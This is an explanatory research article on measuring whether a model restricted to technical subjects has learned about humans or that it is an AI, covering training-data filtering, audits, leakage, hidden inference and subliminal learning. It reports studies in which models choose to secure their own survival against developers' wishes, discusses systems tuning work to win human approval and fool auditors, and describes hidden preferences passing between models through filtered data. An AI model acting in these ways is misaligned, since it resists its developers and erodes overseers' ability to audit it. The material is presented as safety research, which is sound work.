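# Measuring what a domain-restricted AI model knows about humans and itself

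## What it means for a restricted model to be ignorant of humans and of itself

A domain-restricted model is an AI model whose developers limited its training data to certain subjects. Some AI safety researchers have proposed leaving out data about people and AI systems. The model would train on mathematics, physics or engineering, and would never learn how humans think or that it is a trained AI. It is hard to check whether such a restriction worked, because a model can have knowledge that its answers do not show, and because technical texts contain traces of the people who wrote them. Measuring the model's ignorance requires first defining what it should not know and what it means for a neural network to know something.

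### How a network comes to know things

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as some text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences later parts. The weights start out random. In pretraining, a program runs the network over a large body of text, called the corpus. At each point, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program slightly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The network picks up whatever helps it predict, without anyone writing facts into it. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they change with every input, while the weights stay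 fixed after training.

Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a small, chosen set of examples that turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network of 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, going over the corpus about two and a half times. They then fine-tuned one version on only 1,000 examples.

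Fine-tuning is a small stage of training, but it can undo a restriction applied during pretraining. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model pretrained only on English text from before 1931. During part of the fine-tuning, a present-day AI model graded talkie's replies, and an early version came out of that process speaking in listicles, the list format of web articles.

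### The proposal and the reason for it

The best-known proposal for a restricted model is STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which Evan Hubinger described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure that it "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox". Hubinger did not specify which tools could do this, which leaves open how to measure whether a model meets that condition.

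Hubinger's condition is about what a model thinks, which happens in its activations, but restricting the training data limits what the model knows, which is stored in its weights. A model with no knowledge of people can think about them only if its input introduces them or if it works out that they exist. A model that has the knowledge might complete a thousand proofs without using it and then use it on the next problem. Checking a model's thoughts therefore covers only the inputs tested, while finding that the knowledge is missing would cover the rest too. Even then, as Hubinger pointed out, a model that considers only its sandbox could still build other models that consider things outside it.

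For the case for wanting this ignorance, Hubinger refers readers to an earlier essay, *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its operators first test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs seem sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The operators must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

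Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether a design's appeal is good evidence of its quality depends on whether the system contains a model of its judges. Designs that look good to people are usually good, but not always. A system that knows only about transit cannot aim for approval, so if its design looks good, that is decent evidence that the design is good. A system that also knows what people approve of can aim for approval directly, and when bad designs that look good are easier to find than good designs, approval loses its value as evidence. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The mark then measures skill at passing exams, and the higher it is, the less it shows about the student's knowledge of the subject.

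They put the point in terms of mutual information, which is the amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. An audit is worth most when the auditor's judgement is independent of the process that produced the work. If the system used a model of human judgement to produce its designs, the designs and the judgement share information, and to that extent the audit checks the system against itself.

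Removing the human model does not make the audit fully independent. When operators reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they are also selecting for designs that get past them, even if the system knows nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but argue that this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when humans intervene, whereas a system that models its judges can optimise against them all the time. That is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it.

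Mutual information is a matter of degree, so ignorance is too, and a model that has learned a little about its judges makes the audit slightly less reliable. The mutual information will almost never be zero. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them.

### Three layers of knowledge about people

"Knowledge of humans" covers things that differ a good deal in how a model might acquire them and how much they matter to an audit.

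The simplest layer consists of facts about people, such as that adults are mostly between one and a half and two metres tall, that they breathe oxygen, and that a man named Euler worked in St Petersburg. An engineering corpus is full of such facts. For example, standard handrail heights are based on the height of people's hands.

A second layer consists of regularities in what people do. Electricity demand falls at night and on Sundays, and a network that learns to predict demand has learned something about human behaviour, possibly without representing that humans cause the pattern. The third layer consists of models of minds, which are representations of what somebody believes, wants or feels that the network can use to predict what that person will do. Psychologists call the ability to form and use such representations theory of mind.

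Under the audit argument, the third layer is not the only dangerous one, although deceiving people seems to require a view of what they believe. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a predictor could be a statistical fit from descriptions to verdicts that doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, and it would still compromise the audit. So a model might fail every test of theory of mind and still contain too much information about its judges.

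### Knowing about AI and knowing that one is an AI

Self-knowledge here means a model's knowledge that it is a trained AI and its knowledge of its own training, testing and use. This is different from general knowledge about AI. A person can know a lot about amnesia without realising that they have it, and a model can likewise store the sentence "developers test language models before release" without connecting it to the text in front of it.

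*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model's knowledge about AI can be confused with its knowledge that it is an AI. The researchers pretrained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a corpus from which they had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, while keeping what they call basic AI knowledge. They then gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as securing its own survival against its developers' wishes. On one set of questions, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The result is good evidence that reading about AI changes how a model expects an AI assistant to act. But the prompts told both models that they were AI assistants, so the test could not show whether the filtered model would have identified itself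 as one without being told.

Fine-tuning can teach a model with no general knowledge of AI to produce the sentence "I am an AI model", but the model could infer little from it about training, monitoring or shutdown. A measurement of self-knowledge therefore has to test both whether the model produces such a statement and what it can do with it.

### Four states of a piece of knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what it is to believe something, and the disagreement directly affects how to test a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two main views. Representationalists hold that a believer has a stored representation of the fact, ready for use in reasoning and planning. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak as though it were true. A standard objection to dispositionalism is that someone can hold a belief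 without showing it, like a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Representationalism needs a further condition, because it would be odd to call a stored trace a belief if it never played any part in the person's thinking. For a model, this means that knowledge counts as stored when the weights hold it in a form the model's own processing can use, and that a model can store knowledge without showing it.

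A piece of knowledge, such as the proposition that people can hold false beliefs, can be stored in a model and expressed, stored but not expressed, derivable, or absent.

Suppose a model reads that Anna put a key in a drawer and left the room, and that Ben then moved the key to a shelf. When asked where Anna will look first, the model answers "in the drawer", and it still answers correctly when the names, objects and wording change. If its weights hold the general idea that people can be mistaken, the model both stores and expresses that knowledge.

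Suppose a model's weights encode where the key is and, separately, where Anna thinks it is, but its answers never reveal this. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to decline questions about people, or the model may have only ever produced equations and be unable to put the answer into words. This is latent knowledge, which is stored but not expressed. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, produced something close to it. Without changing a model's weights, they blocked it from writing the words that make up an algorithm's name. Its success at programming tasks that call for the algorithm fell by 19–39%. A tester who saw only the failures could have taken them for ignorance, although the model's stored knowledge was unchanged.

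Derivable knowledge is knowledge the model has not stored but could work out from what it has. For example, a corpus might contain nothing about human error but plenty about databases that keep copies on several machines. From this a model can learn that a machine cut off from updates keeps answering from its old copy, so its answers have to be predicted from that copy and not from the current data. If the model also knows that people learn about the world by seeing and hearing, it could infer that someone who was out of the room when something changed will act on outdated information. A filter that searches for passages about people's beliefs would miss the pages on databases.

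How much a model can derive in this way depends on the model and the item. In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to stop three models from recalling 20 classic algorithms by using unlearning, a form of further training that suppresses chosen knowledge. They then set programming tasks with time limits calibrated to each algorithm. Without hints, at least one of the models worked out 11 of the 20 again, including Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. None recovered the other nine. Given a step-by-step hint, two of the three models solved every one at least once. Unlearning does not reliably remove knowledge, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the 11 may have been remembered rather than reinvented. But the models were small, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and a stronger reasoner would presumably get further.

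A model may also be able to derive facts about itself. If its knowledge of events stops at the end of 1930, it has, in principle, enough information to infer when its training data end. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* quotes Duvenaud's view that models like talkie are "not smart enough yet" to work out their cut-off date by introspection. A stronger model trained on the same data could be well informed about its situation even if a weaker one is ignorant of it.

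Knowledge is absent when a model neither stores it nor could reach it by reasoning. A network trained only on algebra, with no observers in its corpus, would lack knowledge of false beliefs in this sense. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) give a small, clean example in *Nothing from Something*. They trained networks of up to 124 million weights on single-digit sums that never used zero as a number, though the symbol did appear as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the networks could then handle sums with zero in them. The networks coped when another digit was held back in the same way, so the obstacle was zero in particular. A few tens or hundreds of examples then brought a large improvement, and networks that had first learned from ordinary English text needed about half as many. A model may therefore need relatively little data to gain knowledge it lacks.

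A model can sometimes use knowledge it was never trained on if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents on hazardous biology from a model's training corpus and found that the model lacked the knowledge but could still use it when they put it in the prompt. A restricted model whose training data never covered the idea of a false belief might likewise apply it competently after one explanatory paragraph.

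Which of these states an item is in depends on the conditions. More time to reason, or a tool such as a code interpreter, can make an absent item derivable, and a better question can get the model to express an unexpressed one. A claim that a model is ignorant therefore has to name the conditions under which it holds. Answers alone do not show which state an item is in, because a model may recall a right answer or work it out, and may answer wrongly despite having latent knowledge.

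### Where the evidence comes from

Most evidence on how to measure this ignorance comes from models that developers restricted for other reasons, and it falls into three kinds.

In the first kind, developers filter hazardous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with 6.9-billion-weight language models. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, do something similar. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for one such model, Evo 2, leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In the second kind, developers remove discussion of AI, as Tice and colleagues did. In the third, developers exclude all text after a given date, as with talkie and the 1913 model.

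Each kind resembles the proposed restriction only in part. The biology experiments are the most thorough, but their target was easier. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, and less well on broad tendencies. Filtering might therefore work on facts about people much as it did on biology. But regularities in behaviour and models of minds are spread across nearly everything humans write, so filtering would probably remove them less successfully than it removed virology. Models trained without discussion of AI are directly relevant to self-knowledge, as are models with an early cut-off date, since nobody in 1930 had described a language model. The date-restricted models can also show how excluded material leaks back in, but not what ignorance of people would look like, because their training data is full of people.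 The corpus for talkie consists of books and newspapers, which are about people throughout, and Levine and colleagues fine-tuned the model partly on etiquette manuals and guides to letter-writing.

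## Auditing the training data for content about people and AI

Auditing the training data is the only way to measure a restricted model's ignorance that doesn't need a finished model, so it can be done before training, when documents are still very easy to remove. Auditors define what the corpus must not contain, flag the documents that match, search the rest by other means, and then read a random sample of what remains.

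### Defining and flagging the excluded content

A definition has to be precise enough that two reviewers would sort documents the same way. "Nothing about people" is too vague. A paper on footbridge vibration has to mention pedestrians, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it is about them. For an engineering corpus, a workable definition might exclude any passage that describes what somebody believes, wants or does, but allow names in citations. It might also come with a list of rulings on borderline cases.

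Small choices of wording in a filter's instructions matter. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with fixed cut-off dates, whose fine-tuning data must not reveal later events. The researchers used a commercial model, gpt-5-nano, to sort the fine-tuning examples into "timeless" and "time-aware", and kept the timeless ones. They instructed it to flag only facts that could become outdated, and their example of text to keep was a sentence about a feature of React 18, a version of a programming library. That sentence will never go out of date, but React 18 came out in 2022, so the sentence would still leak later information to a model with a 2015 cut-off.

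The simplest way to flag documents is with a keyword list, which takes little compute and is easy to inspect. But a list containing "customer" and "believes" would flag a database manual that mentions a customer number and miss "she had no idea the valve was open". A trained classifier does better. It learns from labelled examples to score how likely a document is to belong to the excluded class, and developers then remove every document that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the excluded content, but also more text that they wanted to keep.

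*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared several such methods on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that used the least compute measured the density of names from a list of dangerous items in each document. FastText, a very fast classifier, used words and pairs of neighbouring words. Another method used two language models, one specialised in weapons text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one did. For the method that used the most compute, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of the forbidden content and asked it to judge each document. They also fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples.

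### Precision and recall

A filter's precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the excluded class, and its recall is the share of the excluded class that it flags. Recall matters more for a claim of ignorance, because removing a page by mistake loses some engineering text, while the model may learn about people from a page the filter misses. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and it is close to 1 only when both are. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94.

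These scores come from artificial documents, because Chen and colleagues had no labelled data and used language models to write the test set. The harmful half consisted of answers to questions about weapons, and the harmless half of answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Real documents were harder to classify. When the researchers added Claude's judgement as a second step after the small classifier, the model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

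Precision also depends on how common the excluded content is. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of excluded documents and wrongly flags 6% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, precision and recall are both 94%. In a corpus of 500 million documents, where one in a thousand belongs to the excluded class, the classifier catches 470,000 of the 500,000 excluded documents and wrongly flags about 30 million others, so precision drops to about 1.5%. Recall is still 94%, and the classifier misses 30,000 excluded documents.

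Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so the Anthropic researchers used only the small classifier. They read samples of the documents it flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This check provides evidence about the classifier's precision but not its recall, because the samples didn't include documents it had failed to flag.

Anthropic then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. On multiple-choice questions about weapons, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. The margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reported. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

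Two thirds of the above-chance performance remained after filtering, even though the filter had an F1 score of 0.94. This remaining performance may come from documents the filter missed, or from the general chemistry and biology that the researchers meant to keep. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows much more.

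### Searching and sampling the remainder

Recall is hard to estimate when the excluded content is rare, because estimating it requires counting the documents that the filter missed. If one in 10,000 of the remaining documents is a miss, a reader will have to read 10,000 on average to find one.

Auditors have a better chance of finding documents the filter missed if they search where misses are likely. They can read documents that scored just below the threshold, search for phrases that suggest content about people or AI, or run a different kind of classifier, since the original would miss the same documents again. Each document they find helps correct the filter. But estimating the total number missed requires a random sample, because nobody knows what share of the missed documents a targeted search can find.

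A good filter will often leave so little that the sample contains no excluded documents at all. To see what this proves, let p be the share of remaining documents that belong to the excluded class, and suppose that auditors read n documents at random. The chance that any one of them is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

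(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true share were larger than 3/n, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one hit.

Suppose auditors read 30,000 random documents out of 500 million and find nothing. The upper bound on the residual rate is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, which is 50,000 documents in the full set. If the filter had correctly removed 450,000, its recall would be at least 90%. A single hit in the sample would raise the bound to about 79,000 documents. At a minute per document, reading the sample takes 500 hours. To lower the bound to 500 documents, the auditors would have to find nothing in three million, about 25 years of full-time reading for one person.

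Whether 50,000 documents matter depends on what they contain. Far fewer examples were enough to make Zeng and colleagues' networks better at sums with zero, although those examples were concentrated rather than scattered through a large corpus.

The calculation assumes that readers recognise every hit. If they notice only 80% of them, the 30,000 documents count as 24,000 and the bound rises to 62,500. A language model could read millions of documents affordably, but the bound would then cover only content the model can recognise, and it may overlook the same things as the filter. A bound on documents also counts a stray novel the same as a stray footnote, so auditors who care about the amount of text should sample passages in proportion to length.

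### How later knowledge got into talkie

Nobody has published an audit of a corpus that excludes content about people. The closest case is talkie, a model whose training data was meant to exclude anything about events after 1930. Filtering by date is easier than filtering out people, because it is usually clear whether an event happened before or after a given day, but the filter still missed a good deal of later material.

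Levine and colleagues trained talkie, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. To catch later material, they built a classifier based on n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and removed whole documents that it marked as anachronistic. Such a classifier can use a phrase like "Second World War" as evidence.

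When Levine and colleagues asked the finished model who was president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. They report that an earlier version with 7 billion weights had also learned about Roosevelt's presidency, and that the larger one had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany too.

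Some of this material has a false date. A library catalogue may list the wrong year, or an old book may include a later editor's introduction or footnotes. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. A filter that relies on the catalogue date would accept the whole volume.

Luo and colleagues traced a less obvious version of the same fault in their 1913 model, which could give the date when Czechoslovakia became a republic. Their main source can date journals and other serials by the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so a volume describing the events of 1918 passed the filter. An earlier version of the model gave information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the researchers traced this to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which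 began in 1789. They have not found the source of the model's information about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. Tracing answers back to documents, as they did, is a useful supplement to an audit, but it can only find leaks that show up in answers.

Scanning also introduces text from library stamps and from notices added by digitisation projects. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, donor notes, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their corpus. They mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still writes "Digitized by Google".

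Choosing software to transcribe old text means weighing transcription errors against the risk of adding modern facts. Older character-recognition software makes so many errors that, for the same computing effort, a model trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, are more accurate. But Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into the old text, and are developing their own transcription system. A language model used to clean up a corpus of engineering papers could also insert outside facts, and most audits would miss them because they take place before the cleaning.

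The last route is fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded talkie during training, and talkie's average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The researchers then trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. A grader can influence a model without mentioning a modern fact, because training reinforces the replies it scores highly. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule, requiring every word of a reply in their fine-tuning data to come from a particular passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Modern models still helped to write the questions and select the replies, so even this rule does not completely exclude modern influence.

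The leakage is small when measured by direct questions. When Luo and colleagues asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events after its cut-off, it gave correct information beyond what the question contained for 0.9% of them, or about nine. The version without fine-tuning did so for 0.3%. But the chat version could give the year and further details for only 34.5% of events before the cut-off, and the version without fine-tuning for only 2.9%. Since both versions failed on most of what they were supposed to learn, this test will also miss much of what leaked in.

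Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of present-day web pages. The twin does better than talkie on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that make no sense for 1930 roughly halves the gap. It is a looser match than an unfiltered twin would be. The project's software account, talkie-lm, cautions in its notes on the code that the two corpora differ in subject matter as well as date, so a difference between the models need not come from the cut-off. Levine and colleagues planned a much larger successor for the summer of 2026. The talkie-lm account lists three models, all with 13 billion weights: talkie, its chat version and the twin.

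### Traces of people in technical text

A corpus limited to mathematics, physics and engineering would also contain incidental traces of people, like the library stamp, most obviously names. Papers list authors, their employers and the people they thank. Software can remove most of these names, but removing terms like "Gaussian" or "Dijkstra's algorithm" would damage the technical content. A name on its own reveals little, though.

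The sentences around names contain more information about people. "It was long believed that the series converges" describes a false belief, and a textbook warning about forgetting the boundary term describes a mistake that readers make. Programmers write code comments for each other, and some of these explain the code by what people want, such as "Don't rename this, the accounts team searches for it." Even if developers deleted every comment, the code would still reflect how people behave. For example, forms ask for a new password twice because people mistype, and programs have an undo command because people change their minds.

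Units and devices built for human use reflect human bodies. The lumen, a unit of light, weights each wavelength by the sensitivity of the human eye, so a table that gives lamps' output in both watts and lumens contains information about human vision. Sound meters usually apply a similar correction for human hearing, and keyboards and door handles are shaped to fit human hands.

Chatbot output is probably the worst contaminant for tests of self-knowledge. Since late 2022, people have posted code, answers and documentation written by AI models, often without saying so. Auditors can search for telltale phrases such as "as an AI language model". Replies without such phrases are much harder to recognise, but they still show how an assistant responds to requests.

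The rule of three applies only when readers find nothing, and a definition broad enough to cover undo commands and lumens would match a large share of documents. Auditors would do better to report a separate figure for each kind of content. For instance, they might find no descriptions of anyone's beliefs in 30,000 documents, but find remarks addressed to a reader in one out of twelve. Only the first figure would support a claim that the corpus lacks models of minds, and only if the readers had counted sentences like the one about the series.

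### Inferring what no document states

Even if no remaining document contained excluded content, the model could still learn excluded facts by combining documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction between each city and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement revealed which city it was. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick a typical food of the right country from a list.

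The inference seems to have happened during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the same statements in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step. Knowledge that the corpus only implied had ended up in the weights, without any written reasoning that a monitor could have read.

Several conditions made this possible. The model saw about 5,000 statements per city, all in similar form, and the code name gave it something to attach its conclusion to. In another task, the researchers gave it no such name and had it learn two arithmetic functions from a mixture of their outputs. It identified the pair more often than chance but still did badly. Most importantly, the model already knew about Paris and only had to use the distances to link the code name to that knowledge. A restricted model would have no knowledge of people to connect its clues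 to. It would have to work out for itself the idea of someone who believes things, which is a much bigger step.

The evidence applies better to regularities in behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned models on individual flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance at 90% confidence, so no single document could reveal the bias. The researchers could still tell which coin a model had trained on, from the probabilities it gave for each bias, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A network trained on thousands of server logs could learn the weekly rhythm of human work in the same way, even though each log would pass an audit.

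The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, where the inferences would be far more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and current models are much stronger. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models have a related ability to use facts stated early in training to interpret examples of behaviour they encounter later. A few statements about AI systems left in the training data could therefore become more informative once fine-tuning begins.

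### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Inference of this kind starts from documents that contain relevant evidence, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes an effect for which the documents seem to contain none. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) sets out the standard procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining replies. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

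Part of the signal is how often the teacher model produces each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often but were unrelated to the prompt or to each other. Someone reading the resulting lists would see no reason to object to them, but 40–92% of the effect remained in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

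Tang and colleagues found that the effect can occur even when the teacher and student start from different models, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues thought, but that it is far weaker. With identical Pythia models, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any student in a control group, and among these the probability of naming it rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students beat all the controls, by a median of 0.8 points.

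Researchers disagree about how the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. Most experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the student's instructions in testing differed from those in training. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, the peak vanished and the effect was stronger at lower ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full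 fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues obtained the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong, although the sensitivity to instructions that Nief and colleagues found may well be real.

The traits passed between models in this way have so far been simple. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard procedure worked clearly in only one of four models, and that it failed for a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans". In all these experiments with language models, the student model had already learned what an owl or a cat was. The experiments show that unrelated data can shift a preference, but not that it can teach a model about people when it has no concept of them.

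The effect still matters for a restricted model if its developers use a chatbot to write mathematics exercises or worked solutions, as many now do. The chatbot and the restricted model would normally have different starting weights, so the transfer would probably be weak, but reading the exercises one at a time would not reliably rule it out. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher model answers ordinary questions and a language model that knows the teacher's hidden preference removes every answer in which it finds even a subtle sign of it. The student model still acquires the preference. Later investigators found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data, so the filter had missed some traces. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method called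 SALVE for putting such effects into words, which might help auditors who do not know what they are looking for.

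## Comparing a filtered model with a twin trained on unfiltered data

Auditors can estimate how much excluded content remains in a corpus, but not how much a model will learn from it. To find out, developers can train one model on the filtered corpus and another, the unfiltered twin, on the original corpus. They keep everything else the same, including the architecture, the number of training tokens and the training settings. If the two models score differently on questions about people, the removed text is the most likely reason.

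### Keeping everything else equal

If developers remove text and don't replace it, the filtered model trains on less text than its twin and may do worse at everything. They can repeat some of the text they kept, as Tice and colleagues did when they removed discussion of AI. Their filtered model saw 500 billion tokens in pretraining, like its twin, but only 453.5 billion of these were unique. Developers can also add new text on permitted subjects, which keeps the corpus varied but gives the filtered model more text on those subjects than its twin had.

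The twin can match the filtered model's total token budget or the amount of in-domain text it trains on. The choice probably matters little when a filter removes a tenth of the corpus, but a restriction to mathematics, physics and engineering would remove most of a typical web corpus. If 5% survived, developers would have to repeat that text twenty times or find a great deal of new technical writing to fill the original token budget. Either way, the restricted model would train on far more physics than a twin with the same budget, and might well beat it at physics. A twin trained on as much physics along with everything else would need a budget about twenty times as large.

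Models also differ when their training data is identical, because a number called the seed determines their random starting weights and the order of the documents. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how small language models learn grammar, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy was 0.5 percentage points on one kind of grammar question and 2.5 on another. With one model per condition, a three-point gap on the second kind of question would be well within normal variation.

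Developers who train with several seeds can also compare models in pairs. Dai and colleagues removed chosen sentences from the corpus and retrained each of the five models from its original starting weights. If the removal made no difference, each retrained model would be as likely to beat its original as to lose to it, and the chance of all five doing worse would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. With four pairs the chance would be 1/16, or about 6%, which is above the 5% threshold researchers commonly use.

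This is affordable only for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with 67 million weights each to test their method, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours in total. Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion weights and trained only one per condition. A single model of that size took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost around $35,000.

Repeating the experiment with new seeds still does not separate the effect of losing text about people from the effect of having less text overall. To separate them, developers need a third model, trained after removing an equal amount of unrelated text. That text should be similar to the text about people except in subject. For each sentence that Dai and colleagues removed on purpose, they removed a random sentence of the same length, with similarly common words, from the control model's corpus.

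### A difference of differences

The simplest measure of a filter's effect is how far the filtered model falls behind its twin on questions about people. But it may be slightly worse at everything, so developers should subtract how far it falls behind on a subject they left in. If T stands for the twin's scores and F for the filtered model's, the effect specific to the filter is:

(T_social − F_social) − (T_physics − F_physics)

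Suppose the twin answers 72% of social questions and 74% of physics questions correctly, while the filtered model answers 48% and 70%. The filtered model is 24 points behind on social questions and 4 points behind on physics, so 24 − 4 = 20 points are specific to the filter. Economists use the same calculation to estimate the effects of policies and call it difference-in-differences.

The subtraction assumes that a general loss of ability lowers social and physics scores by the same number of points. The model that lost unrelated text can be used to test this. If it scores 68% on social questions and 70% on physics, losing text has lowered each score by four points, and the 20-point estimate holds. If it scores 60% and 70%, losing unrelated text has lowered its social score by 12 points, perhaps because social questions draw on a wider range of reading. Only the remaining 60 − 48 = 12 points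 would then be due to removing the topic.

Developers also have to choose the comparison subject carefully, because a filter can damage a model's knowledge of subjects close to its target. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text and tested their models on biology and more distant subjects. Their most precise filters slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on the distant subjects. For a filter that removes text about people, animal behaviour might serve as the nearby subject and materials science as the distant one.

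The 20-point estimate combines four scores, each with sampling error. With 500 questions on each subject, the estimate's standard error is about 4 points if the scores vary independently, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 28 before allowing for differences between seeds.

A filtered model can also still have a lot of the knowledge after a 20-point effect. If the questions have four options, guessing scores 25%. The twin scores 47 points above that and the filtered model 23, so the filtered model has kept about half of the twin's margin. Developers who want to claim that a filtered model is ignorant of a subject should report its distance from chance alongside the difference of differences.

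### What removing discussion of AI changed

The twin experiment most relevant to self-knowledge is Tice and colleagues' study of AI discourse. Their blocklist filter removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer" (the design behind most language models). It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills". The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a later stage with more carefully chosen text. Some of the flagged text probably had nothing to do with AI, since "transformer" can also mean a device that changes voltage.

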